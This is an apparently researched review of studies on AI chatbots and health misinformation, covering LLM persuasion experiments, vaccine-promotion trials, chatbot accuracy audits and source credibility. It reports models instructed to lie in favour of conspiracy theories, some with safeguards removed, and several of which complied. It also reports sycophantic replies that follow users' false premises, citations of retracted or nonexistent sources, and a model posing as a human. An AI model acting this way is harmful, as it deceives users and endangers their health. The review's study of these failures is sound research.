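A well-targeted argument can be false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed an LLM to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Afterwards, they told participants if the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims.

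With a standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Results were similar with a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The difference between the two directions was not significant in either case, so on average the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Large changes in belief, however, were more often toward the truth. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

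Participants in that same experiment were poor judges of which AI to trust. On average, they rated the strength of the arguments 4.1 out of 5 for the AI that promoted the theory and 3.8 for the AI that debunked it. They also found the AI that promoted the theory more informative and less adversarial. A company that improves its health chatbot based on how helpful users say it is could reward the wrong answers.

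The main safeguard the team tested was an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the AI was promoting the theory, this instruction reduced the rise in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it did not do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. When it did comply, it was less persuasive than it was without the instruction.

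The remaining 4.6 points are hard to eliminate because true statements can mislead. An AI could tell the mother that autism diagnoses rose in the same decades as the number of recommended childhood vaccines. That is correct but leaves out the broader diagnostic criteria and greater awareness that explain much of the rise. A fact-checker who checked the reply sentence by sentence would find nothing false.

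Correcting people in a second conversation also worked, bringing belief 5.8 points below its starting level in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second. But the correction came straight after the misleading conversation, whereas a parent who gets bad advice from a chatbot may not hear a correction for months, if at all.

In the fourth experiment, the team tested four newer models with their normal safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed the instruction to promote the theory, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Companies can evidently build models that resist this kind of misuse, but in early 2026 most of the leading companies had not.

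Participants' willingness to support the theory publicly changed differently from their beliefs. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI debunked it, and rose by no more than 9 points after any of the models promoted it. These were mock posts, so they measure intention, but they suggest that people are more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe.

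### How accurate chatbots are on health myths

A health chatbot is more likely to mislead people through factual errors than through deliberate lies, because few health services would tell it to lie. An argument based on an error can still persuade people.

The best-known audit appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five popular chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts judged 49.6% of the replies problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic.

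That figure is a poor guide to what the mother would read today. Tiller's team tested the chatbots in February 2025, and the companies have replaced those models several times since. The team also designed its questions to push the chatbots towards bad answers, and CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* notes that this may have overstated the problem. HealthDay's *AI health advice could do more harm than good study warns* reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and did poorly on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Open-ended questions produced worse answers, and some replies cited sources that did not exist.

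Newer work addresses different questions, so it can't show exactly how much the models have improved, but it does show that some of the same weaknesses remain. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), released in November, describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Private clinics sell stem cell treatments for all three conditions, and the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from such providers. A parent asking about autism could get a correct answer to a question about vaccines and a link to an unproven treatment in response to another.

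Chatbots can also cite retracted research. In October, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). ChatGPT recommended a study as "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. This is one example, but retraction matters a great deal for the MMR claim, which became famous through a 1998 paper that the *Lancet* later retracted.

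Auditors have to invent questions or collect them from public forums because they can't see what people ask chatbots. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that when a chatbot's answer harms someone, no record of it exists outside the company that runs the chatbot.

### Agreeing with the user

LLMs tend to agree with users even when they are wrong, which researchers call *sycophancy*. This is a particular problem for corrections because the people who most need them are those who confidently state false beliefs.

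Patients often build a mistaken belief into a question instead of stating it, as the mother would if she asked how long to delay the MMR vaccine so that her son's brain could cope with it. A good doctor would correct the assumption rather than suggest a number of months. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 real questions of this kind from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. In each case, the clinician corrected an assumption and answered a different question from the one the patient had asked. These cases made up about 3% of the 33,090 exchanges searched.

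The team then gave the questions to several LLMs and checked whether each reply addressed the false assumption and whether it still answered the question as if the assumption were true.

| Model | Addressed the false assumption | Went along with it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |

If both columns describe the same set of replies, at least 61% of GPT-5's did both:

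88 + 73 − 100 = 61

One question came from a 67-year-old woman on insulin who had stubbed her toe. She said the toe was red and asked how to remove a splinter. She needed urgent care because infections in diabetic feet can spread quickly. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then explained how to do it.

GPT-5 also did the scoring, which might have favoured its own replies, but it agreed with two physicians on 93% of the labels they checked. The tested models date from August and November 2025, making these results about six to nine months more recent than the *BMJ Open* audit. The models usually noticed the mistake and said so, but then gave advice that followed from it anyway. An audit that checked only for false statements would have passed many of these replies.

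Testing whether a chatbot will keep to a correct answer once the user objects takes more than one question. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) has a simulated user dispute the chatbot's reply to a medical question. Depending on the version, the user just disagrees, cites an invented study, or claims that leading experts and new guidelines support them. The mother similarly answers the chatbot's first correction by saying that drug companies pay for the research. She could also cite the CDC's altered web page, which would be harder for a chatbot to dismiss than an invented study.

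The debunking experiments largely avoid this problem because the researchers tell the LLM which claim is false and instruct it to argue against it. The mother normally gives a general assistant such as ChatGPT no such instruction. The most encouraging evidence for assistants comes from *Just the Facts*, where belief fell about as much in the group whose AI aimed only to inform people as in the other groups. But that AI, too, had instructions to provide relevant facts and counterarguments. An assistant could tell the mother that the vaccine doesn't cause autism and then help her work out how long to delay it, which would leave her son unvaccinated despite the correction.

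## Health chatbots tested against leaflets and usual care

In randomised trials, talking to a health chatbot makes people more willing to have a child vaccinated or to take a cancer screening test, but usually no more so than reading an official leaflet. In two trials a chatbot did increase vaccinations, and in both it also helped people find out where and how to get the vaccine. Few of the trials measured whether people still believed a false claim, so most are only indirect evidence about debunking.

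### Equal time with a chatbot and a leaflet

Much of this research concerns the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancers. The most careful comparison comes from a University of Pennsylvania team, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. Their 1,297 participants were parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who had a child eligible for the vaccine. On average, the parents put the likelihood of vaccinating that child within a year at 27 out of 100. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

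- no message;
- official web pages about the vaccine from a government health agency, about 600 words long;
- a "default" chatbot, which wrote in the model's usual style, with long replies and bullet points;
- a "conversational" chatbot, which kept its replies short and informal.

Parents had to spend at least three minutes with the pages or the chatbot. They had given their first rating at least a week earlier, so they were less likely to remember it and give a higher one to please the researchers. The table shows how much more intention rose in each group than in the group with no message.

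| Group | Right after | Day 15 | Day 45 (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official pages | 13.5 points (d = 0.53) | 6.1 | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) |
| Default chatbot | 12.1 points (d = 0.48) | 3.3 | 3.7 (−0.05 to 7.5) |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 points (d = 0.33) | 3.8 | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |

The default chatbot and the official pages worked about equally well at first. The conversational chatbot did 5.1 points worse than the pages (interval 0.7 to 9.4), so making a chatbot sound more natural may make it somewhat less effective.

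By day 45, only the official pages still had a statistically significant effect. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), the university's announcement, quotes the senior author as saying that the web page's effect "actually lasted longer". The evidence for that is weak. The pages also lost more than half of their effect, and the default chatbot's effect narrowly missed significance. In a direct comparison at day 45, the chatbot was 2.2 points behind the pages, with an interval from 6.1 points behind to 1.8 ahead.

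Missing answers add to the uncertainty. An earlier version of the study, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), analysed only the 930 parents who completed the first two surveys and passed the checks. Of those, 781 gave usable answers at day 15 and 671 did at day 45, the latter about half of the 1,297. In that version, neither chatbot had a detectable effect at day 15. In the later version, only the conversational chatbot did. The ranking of the two styles therefore depends on how the team handled missing answers, which makes it too unreliable to guide a choice between them.

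No group became detectably more likely to report that the child had received the vaccine. By day 45, 82 children had. The odds were 1.72 times as high with the default chatbot as with no message, but the interval runs from 0.89 to 3.31. If about 5% of children in the group with no message were vaccinated, groups of 324 had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the other group reached about 11%:

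2.8 × √((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 324) ≈ 0.06

The trial could therefore have missed anything smaller than a doubling.

A larger American trial also found little between a chatbot and a brochure. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports on 7,368 people recruited in October 2025, who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. They talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read a brochure from the CDC, or talked to GPT-4 Turbo about something else. Compared with the unrelated chat, intention rose as follows:

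| Intention to vaccinate | AI dialogue | CDC brochure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sons | 9.73 points | 8.04 points | 1.69 (p = 0.27) |
| Daughters | 7.72 points | 5.51 points | 2.21 (p = 0.12) |

The p-values imply intervals of roughly −1.3 to 4.7 points for sons and −0.6 to 5.0 for daughters. The dialogue may have a small advantage, but one of more than about 5 points is unlikely. The dropout rate was 14.2% in the brochure group, 11.9% in the dialogue group and 5.1% in the unrelated chat group. The results held when the researchers assumed that dropouts had not changed their minds.

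The dialogue was also more likely than the brochure to raise someone's intention by a large amount, such as more than 30 points. This could matter because a parent who moves from 40 to 75 seems more likely to act than seven parents who each move by 5. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so another trial needs to confirm it.

In an earlier trial by Xu and colleagues, a chatbot beat a leaflet by 4 points for sons and 3.5 points for daughters. Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents in that trial talked to the chatbot for twelve minutes on average but had to spend only one minute with the leaflet. The extra time could explain the chatbot's lead.

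In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. One group read a patient summary from a medical journal, a second read a single message that GPT-4.1 had written for someone of their age and gender, a third talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot, and a fourth read a short story. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the task. Compared with the story, the chatbot raised intention to take a stool test by 13.8 points, the single message by 12.9 and the patient summary by 7.5. For colonoscopy, which is more invasive, neither AI format raised intention more than the summary did.

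The patient summary may have been a weaker comparison than the HPV pages, because it required nearly an eleventh-grade American reading level, while the AI texts required about a ninth-grade level. People also spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the single message, with no detectable added benefit. Similarly, one tailored message produced most of the effect against conspiracy theories. The team could not show that the two formats were equivalent, because the chatbot might have been up to 4.8 points better for stool tests. The share of participants who did not finish ranged from 2% in the story group to 7.3% in the single-message group, and the team did not check whether participants went on to take a test.

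The chatbots in these trials made few factual errors. A clinician found none in 50 replies from the Pennsylvania HPV trial, though the team had drawn them from replies an AI rated high on evidence. Two clinicians found none in 100 messages about bowel cancer. Samples this small can miss a problem. If 6% of replies contained errors, a sample of 50 would still have none about 5% of the time. In the October 2025 trial, an AI with web search checked all 15,559 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and judged about 60 (0.4%) medically inaccurate.

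Those rates are far below the ones in audits of general chatbots, but the task was easier because each chatbot covered only one topic, on which official advice is clear.

### Trials with weaker comparisons

One trial concerned the vaccine that the mother in the example is refusing. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* describes an experiment in August and September 2025 with 180 hesitant American parents. Half saw a four-panel briefing about the MMR vaccine and then had a motivational interview with an LLM. The other half saw a briefing about car seats and chatted about them. Intention to vaccinate was 1.03 points higher in the first group on a scale from 1 to 7 (interval 0.72 to 1.34), which is about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate sample of 66 people showed a similar difference in a later survey.

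This gain is larger than in either HPV trial, but advice about car seats doesn't give people a reason to vaccinate. The experiment can't show whether the conversation added anything to the four panels, or whether the mother would have responded as well to a leaflet.

More contact with a chatbot doesn't guarantee a bigger effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, gave hesitant adults in Hong Kong five weekly lessons about COVID-19 vaccines, each lasting about an hour and including a conversation with a chatbot. A comparison group got weekly WhatsApp links to government websites on the same subjects. The team followed 177 participants for six months. Hesitancy, the main outcome, fell with no reliable difference between the groups. The chatbot group reported feeling readier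 to be vaccinated just after the programme (d = 0.52), but completed fewer of its sessions than the comparison group (76% against 89%). The team also removed what it calls "the 30% top outliers" before the analysis, which makes the gain in readiness hard to trust.

Earlier chatbots had mostly changed attitudes. *Effectiveness of chatbots in increasing uptake, intention, and attitudes* (2024) reviewed 12 studies published between 2019 and 2023, when most chatbots probably still worked from scripts. Across six randomised trials, the average effect was 0.34 on attitudes to vaccination and 0.11 on intentions, but the effect on intentions was indistinguishable from zero. The newer trials found clearer gains in intention, but the comparison groups differed, so this doesn't prove that LLMs are more persuasive. In one trial in the review, 50.5% of older adults got a flu vaccine after a chatbot gave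 them tailored messages, compared with 35.3% after untailored ones.

### Trials that counted vaccinations

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with parents of girls in 180 middle-school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. The researchers randomised whole classes, so that parents in 90 classes could use an HPV chatbot for two weeks and parents in the other 90 got usual care, meaning whatever promotion of the vaccine was already going on locally. The chatbot combined GPT-4 with an expert-checked database of facts about the virus, rebuttals of rumours, vaccine prices, clinic locations and information about making an appointment. Public health experts had checked the database. Coordinators sent the parents a link to the chatbot every four days.

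Within the two weeks, 92 of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group (7.1%) had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 25 of 1,377 (1.8%) in the usual-care group. Nearly all of these were bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and 1 in the other had received the vaccine. Dividing 1 by the difference between the two rates gives the number of parents who would need the chatbot for one extra girl to reach each outcome:

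- vaccinated or booked: 1 / (92/1,294 − 25/1,377) ≈ 19
- vaccinated: 1 / (17/1,294 − 1/1,377) ≈ 81

The chatbot's true effect probably lies between these figures. Official records confirmed the vaccinations, but parents reported the bookings themselves. Many parents wanted the vaccine that protects against nine types of the virus, which costs $183 and often has a waiting list of six months or more, so some bookings will have led to a vaccination after the trial ended, while some parents will have given up.

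About 19% of parents in each group dropped out before the final survey, and the analysis excluded them. If none of them booked or vaccinated, the first figure rises from 19 to 23, so the dropouts do not undermine the main result.

However, the share of parents who said they were willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it. Confidence in the vaccine rose slightly in both. Neither change differed reliably between the groups. Willingness was originally a joint main outcome, but the team made it a secondary one before the main enrolment began, after learning that it could get vaccination records.

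*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a Hong Kong trial with a stronger comparison group and a longer follow-up. The trial recruited 374 people aged 65 or over who had never had the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia and is free at that age. Both groups received a session through WhatsApp each month for four months. The comparison group was sent a standard three-minute video in which a doctor explained the risks and the vaccine, using the information the government was already giving out.

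In the other group, the chatbot began each session by asking people about their vaccination plans and chose its material accordingly. People with no intention of getting the vaccine saw a video about the disease. Those who intended to get it but had no plan saw a video about safety in which older people described their mild side effects. Those ready to get vaccinated received the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals and ticked a box to say when and where they would go. The chatbot answered questions by matching keywords to a prepared list, so these results are not evidence about LLMs.

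At the final survey, a year after the sessions ended, 55 of 187 people in the tailored group (29.4%) had been vaccinated, compared with 35 of 187 (18.7%) in the video group. That is one extra vaccination for every 9.4 people in the tailored group, though the interval runs from 5.2 to 47.7. All 90 vaccinated people provided a receipt. Dropout was 16.6% in the tailored group and 13.4% in the video group.

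### How intention and vaccination come apart

The Pennsylvania trial raised intention without a detectable gain in vaccination, and the Chinese trial did the reverse. Both results make sense if the parents in the two trials differed in how close they were to acting. The Pennsylvania parents' average intention started at 27 out of 100 and rose 13.5 points to about 41, so a typical parent still thought she probably wouldn't vaccinate. Alison Buttenheim, one of the researchers, told Penn Engineering that "vaccination is more than a communication problem." Parents who had changed their minds still needed an appointment, and perhaps a visit to a paediatrician, within 45 days.

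In China, 961 of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group were already willing to vaccinate before seeing the chatbot. All 92 who booked or vaccinated could have come from those 961 without anyone changing their mind. Willingness did not rise, even though the team counted every parent who had booked or vaccinated as "strongly willing", which should have pushed it up.

Practical help is the most plausible reason uptake rose in China and Hong Kong. Both chatbots told people where to go, and the one in Hong Kong also got them to choose a time. Sehgal and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 88 randomised trials in which correcting misinformation and providing information had no detectable effect on vaccination rates, while making vaccines easier to get worked better. But offering help isn't always enough. The Pennsylvania team showed its American participants a link for booking a vaccine appointment,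 and none of the 202 who had read the official pages clicked it.

The Chinese chatbot may also have worked by sending parents to a doctor or nurse. In the chatbot group, 49.1% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in usual care. In the usual-care group, there was about one booking or vaccination for every ten consultations. If the extra consultations led to bookings at the same rate, they would account for about 3 of the 5.3 percentage points that the chatbot gained:

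(49.1 − 17.6) × 25/242 ≈ 3.3

This is a rough estimate, because the decision to book may have led some parents to consult someone, rather than the other way round.

Longer access seems a weaker explanation. Parents could use the chatbot for two weeks, but they typically logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about the minimum time in the Pennsylvania trial. Two weeks of access may help simply because parents can ask a question on the day they have one. Parents who used the chatbot more than twice were about twice as likely to book or vaccinate as the rest. This is a correlation, and parents already planning to vaccinate had more reason to come back.

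The comparison with usual care is the main reason to doubt that the conversations themselves led parents to book or vaccinate. The chatbot group got a reminder about HPV every four days and the usual-care group got none, so some parents might have booked after any message from the school. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this. Of the 1,051 parents confirmed to have talked with the chatbot, 69 (6.6%) booked or vaccinated, compared with 23 (9.5%) of the other 243 in the group. The gap could be due to chance, and some of the 243 probably used the chatbot under details that the team couldn't match, or left it to a spouse. Still, if the conversations caused most of the bookings, confirmed users should have booked or vaccinated at a higher rate than the others.

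Other biases in the trial could instead have made the chatbot's effect look smaller. Classes in the same school could be in different groups, so daughters may have passed on what their parents had learned to classmates in the other group. The baseline survey may also have made usual-care parents think about the vaccine. The Hong Kong trial is more convincing on this point, because both groups heard from a chatbot equally often. But that trial combined tailored videos, quick answers and practical help, and nobody has tested which of them mattered.

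### Would anyone read the leaflet?

Defenders of chatbots can argue that the Pennsylvania trial made the official pages look more effective than they would be in practice. The researchers paid parents to take part and made them stay on the page for three minutes, whereas many parents would close it after a few seconds. Sehgal says "maybe, maybe not" about whether hesitant parents would choose to read for that long, and notes that chatbots are more interactive. His participants spent about 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the pages.

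The reply has force, because what a health service gains depends on how many people use the material as well as on how much it changes each of them. If the effects in the trial hold for people who choose freely, the default chatbot would match the pages right afterwards by attracting 11% more people:

13.48 / 12.13 ≈ 1.11

Based on the day 45 estimates, it would need about 58% more (5.88 / 3.71), though both estimates are very uncertain. The Hong Kong trial suggests what might be realistic. In that trial, 79.7% of people completed at least one session with the tailored chatbot, compared with 57.8% of those sent a link to the standard video, a relative difference of 38%.

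But parents can ignore a chatbot too. The trial in China relied on class teachers to recruit parents and on repeated reminders to get them to open the chatbot. Most people who visited the public website for debunking conspiracy theories never finished a conversation. None of these trials offered a chatbot to one group and a leaflet to another, let people spend as little time as they liked, and included everyone in the results, so the claim that people will use chatbots more than leaflets is reasonable but unproven.

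### Few trials measured a false belief

Persuading a parent to vaccinate and correcting a false belief are different tasks. Before the Pennsylvania trial, parents rated how important 13 possible reasons were for not having vaccinated their child. They rated side effects highest, at 70 out of 100, followed by the view that it was a family decision (68) and the child not being sexually active (65). A worry about side effects may rest on misinformation, but the view that vaccination is a family decision contains nothing to debunk. Both chatbots and the official pages lowered the average importance parents gave these reasons, but lower ratings don't show whether anyone stopped believing something false.

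The table shows what the main trials found for each outcome. "None found" means that the groups did not differ detectably.

| Trial | Compared with | False belief | Intention | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV | Official pages | Not reported | No better, or worse | None found |
| October 2025 trial, HPV | CDC brochure | Not reported | None found | Not reported |
| Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, bowel cancer | Patient summary | Not reported | Better for stool tests only | Not reported |
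| MMR trial | Car-seat advice | Not reported | Better | Not reported |
| Hou and colleagues, HPV | Usual care | Better | None found | Better |
| Wang and colleagues, pneumococcal | Standard video | Not reported | Better | Better |

Hou and colleagues asked parents about four rumours concerning HPV and its vaccine. The chatbot group's score rose from 2.5 to 2.7 correct answers, while the other group's stayed at 2.4. After adjustment, the chatbot raised the score by 0.32 of an answer. With a standard deviation of about 1.5, that is a d of roughly 0.2, half the average for corrections of health misinformation on social media. But the team measured the effect up to two weeks after parents used the chatbot, and many parents had never believed the rumours, so their scores had little room to improve.

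*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer fall in belief in a trial of conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Participants who knew they were arguing with an AI became 7.1 points less confident in such a theory, while a control group became 0.8 points more confident. About 12% of the first group ended up on the sceptical side of the scale, compared with fewer than 1% of the controls.

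Ballot and colleagues report this as d = 0.63 and call it substantial next to the 0.40 for ordinary health corrections. The two numbers are not in the same units, however. Theirs appears to divide the difference by the spread of people's changes, instead of the spread of their beliefs:

7.88 / √((16.65² + 5.77²) / 2) ≈ 0.63

Most people in the control group barely changed their answers, so that spread is small and d is large. The 7.9-point difference is a better guide to the size of the effect, and it is smaller than the 12 to 17 points in the first experiments on conspiracy theories.

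The weakest evidence comes from a study without a control group. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, had 149 American students use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about flu vaccines and climate change. Another 68 opened the study but did not complete it. Misconceptions about flu vaccines fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a seven-point scale, while those about climate change stayed at 2.20. Students may have given better answers the second time because they had guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Their attitudes became more favourable on both topics, even though their misconceptions about climate change stayed the same, so here too a change in attitude is not reliable evidence of a change in belief.

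None of these trials tested whether a chatbot reduces belief in a false health claim more than an official leaflet does, which is the comparison most needed to judge a debunking chatbot. A planned trial led by Leesa Lin, who also worked on the trial in China, comes close. According to a trial registry entry that Syfrah (2026) reproduces, researchers intend to recruit 5,000 parents in the UK, the Netherlands, Croatia, Latvia and Slovakia. Parents will either use a chatbot that teaches them to recognise misleading techniques or see a UNICEF infographic that sets three vaccine myths beside the facts. They will then judge ten statements about childhood vaccines, six of them false. The entry, last updated in May 2026, lists the trial as not yet recruiting.

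The planned chatbot relies mainly on prebunking, and parents will answer questions in the same sitting, so the trial won't show whether a correction lasts or leads to a vaccination. A University of Maryland project may help show whether it leads to a vaccination. Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* describes plans to test an HPV chatbot against a CDC pamphlet online, then run a second trial in Baltimore clinics, including paediatricians' offices, where a parent who changes her mind could have her child vaccinated.

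## Trust and credibility when the corrector is an AI

In a large experiment on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, an AI reduced false beliefs by about the same amount whether participants thought it was an AI or a human expert. When researchers gave people a reason to think the AI was biased against them, its corrections lost about a quarter of their effect. Labeling did matter in a COVID-19 experiment, where participants changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to a person. Trust also affects whether someone opens a chatbot, but we can learn little about that from these experiments because everyone in them had agreed to take part.

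### Expertise and trustworthiness

Psychologists divide a source's credibility into *expertise*, the ability to make accurate statements, and *trustworthiness*, the willingness to say what one believes to be correct. The mother in the example may accept that a chatbot knows more about vaccine research than she does, but her complaint that drug companies pay for the studies is about trustworthiness.

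Guillory and Geraci (2013) tested trustworthiness and expertise separately in *Correcting erroneous inferences in memory*. Participants read that a politician had taken a bribe, and then that someone denied it. A denial from a highly trustworthy source made them rely less on the bribe when they later answered questions about the story, but a denial from a source with more expertise and only moderate trustworthiness did not.

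The test of expertise used a strange set of sources. Ecker and Antonio (2021) point out in *Can you believe it?* that the high-expertise sources included the politician himself and his campaign manager, while one low-expertise source was his rival's wife. These people differ more in how close they were to the events than in what they know, and all of them have a motive to lie.

Ecker and Antonio therefore chose sources that 80 people had already rated for trustworthiness and expertise. In their first experiment, 53 students read several invented news reports. In one, fish die in a river, suspicion falls on a mining company, and a named man says the mine caused no contamination. Depending on the version, he was, for example, a biologist at the water department or an employee of the mine. Across two experiments, trustworthiness again affected how well the denial worked and expertise did not.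 Denials from untrustworthy sources had no effect.

With 53 people who each read every version, the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about:

2.8 / √53 ≈ 0.38 standard deviations

Studies could have missed a small benefit of expertise. Trustworthiness isn't a complete remedy either, because even denials that participants rated as highly credible left much of the false claim's influence in place. Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis found that this remaining influence was strongly linked to the credibility of whoever made the false claim, but found no reliable link to the corrector's credibility.

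The corrector's credibility relative to the claim's original source may matter more than the corrector's credibility alone. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, argue that it is rational to keep relying on a claim if the source that withdraws it is less credible than the source that made it. The mother heard her claim from a friend with no obvious reason to lie.

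These findings predict that a chatbot will gain little from seeming expert if its user doubts the motives of the company behind it. But the denials in the experiments gave readers almost nothing to judge except the speaker. When the chatbot points out the timing of the first dose, the mother can check the argument herself. AI dialogues persuade mainly through facts and arguments, so distrust should weaken them less than it weakened a one-line denial about a mine.

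### Human and AI labels

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues had 955 people talk to GPT-4o for two rounds about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and they also varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a human-like style.

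Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and belief in the other claims by about 5. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference. The deception only partly worked. In their final comments, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

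The null result is less precise than it sounds. The researchers estimated the gap between the two types of belief at 5.1 points, with an interval from 2.75 to 7.48. Because the label also split the sample roughly in half, its estimate should have a similar margin of error:

(7.48 − 2.75) / 2 ≈ 2.4 points

The average effect was about 7.5 points, so the label could have changed it by a quarter without the experiment detecting it.

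Ballot and colleagues did find a difference in their trial on COVID-19 conspiracy theories. One group knew they were arguing with an AI, while another believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The same model wrote all the replies, with artificial delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make the human story believable. Belief fell by 12.9 points in the group told they were talking to a human and by 7.1 points in the group that knew about the AI, a gap of 5.9 points (interval 2.6 to 9.2).

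The team had predicted the opposite, expecting people to be less defensive with a machine, but participants rated the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening. None of the invented people was a medical expert, so the result fits the earlier finding that trustworthiness matters more than expertise. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and those who had just changed their minds may have rated their conversation partner more favorably as a result.

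A bigger problem is that the team excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. That is about a third of the human-label group, and nobody in the AI-label group faced the same test. The people who remained may have been more trusting in general, as the team acknowledges. If the 87 had stayed in and their beliefs had not changed at all, the average fall in the human-label group would have been:

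(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 0) / 269 ≈ 8.7 points

The human label's advantage would then shrink from 5.9 points to less than 2. If their beliefs had fallen as much as the AI-label group's, the advantage would be about 4 points. The label may therefore matter for health topics, but its effect is probably smaller than the published figure.

A health service could not honestly label a chatbot's answers as human. It could have a nurse check and deliver AI-drafted answers, but neither experiment tested that.

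### Warnings about bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, gave people a reason to distrust the AI before they talked to it. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them truthfully. Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens:

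- a blank waiting screen;
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party the person opposed;
- the same partisan warning, with details and a photograph linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party.

The fourth screen showed only true information, but it could make Altman look like an ally of either side. According to DiGiuseppe and Robison, Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

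Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning removed this share of the effect:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

The interval is 16% to 40%. The milder partisan warning removed 23%. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

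The general warning, which told people to treat AI systems as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth", made no detectable difference. Many chatbots display similar disclaimers. These may still do some harm, since the estimate is consistent with a loss of up to about 17% of the effect, but both partisan warnings reduced the effect significantly more than the general one.

People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which looks like motivated reasoning. The AI could answer their objections but still persuaded them less. Even so, the correction kept nearly three-quarters of its effect, whereas denials from untrustworthy sources in Ecker and Antonio's experiments had no effect. The AI's arguments probably explain the difference, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

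The experiments on labels and warnings are compatible, because a partisan warning gives people a reason to expect the AI to mislead them, while the label "AI" only identifies what they are talking to. The results could also differ partly by chance, since Boissin and colleagues could have missed an effect as large as 28%. For some people, the label itself may have become a reason for distrust. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of AI after disappointing experiences and bad publicity, and that they are more wary when the topic is their health.

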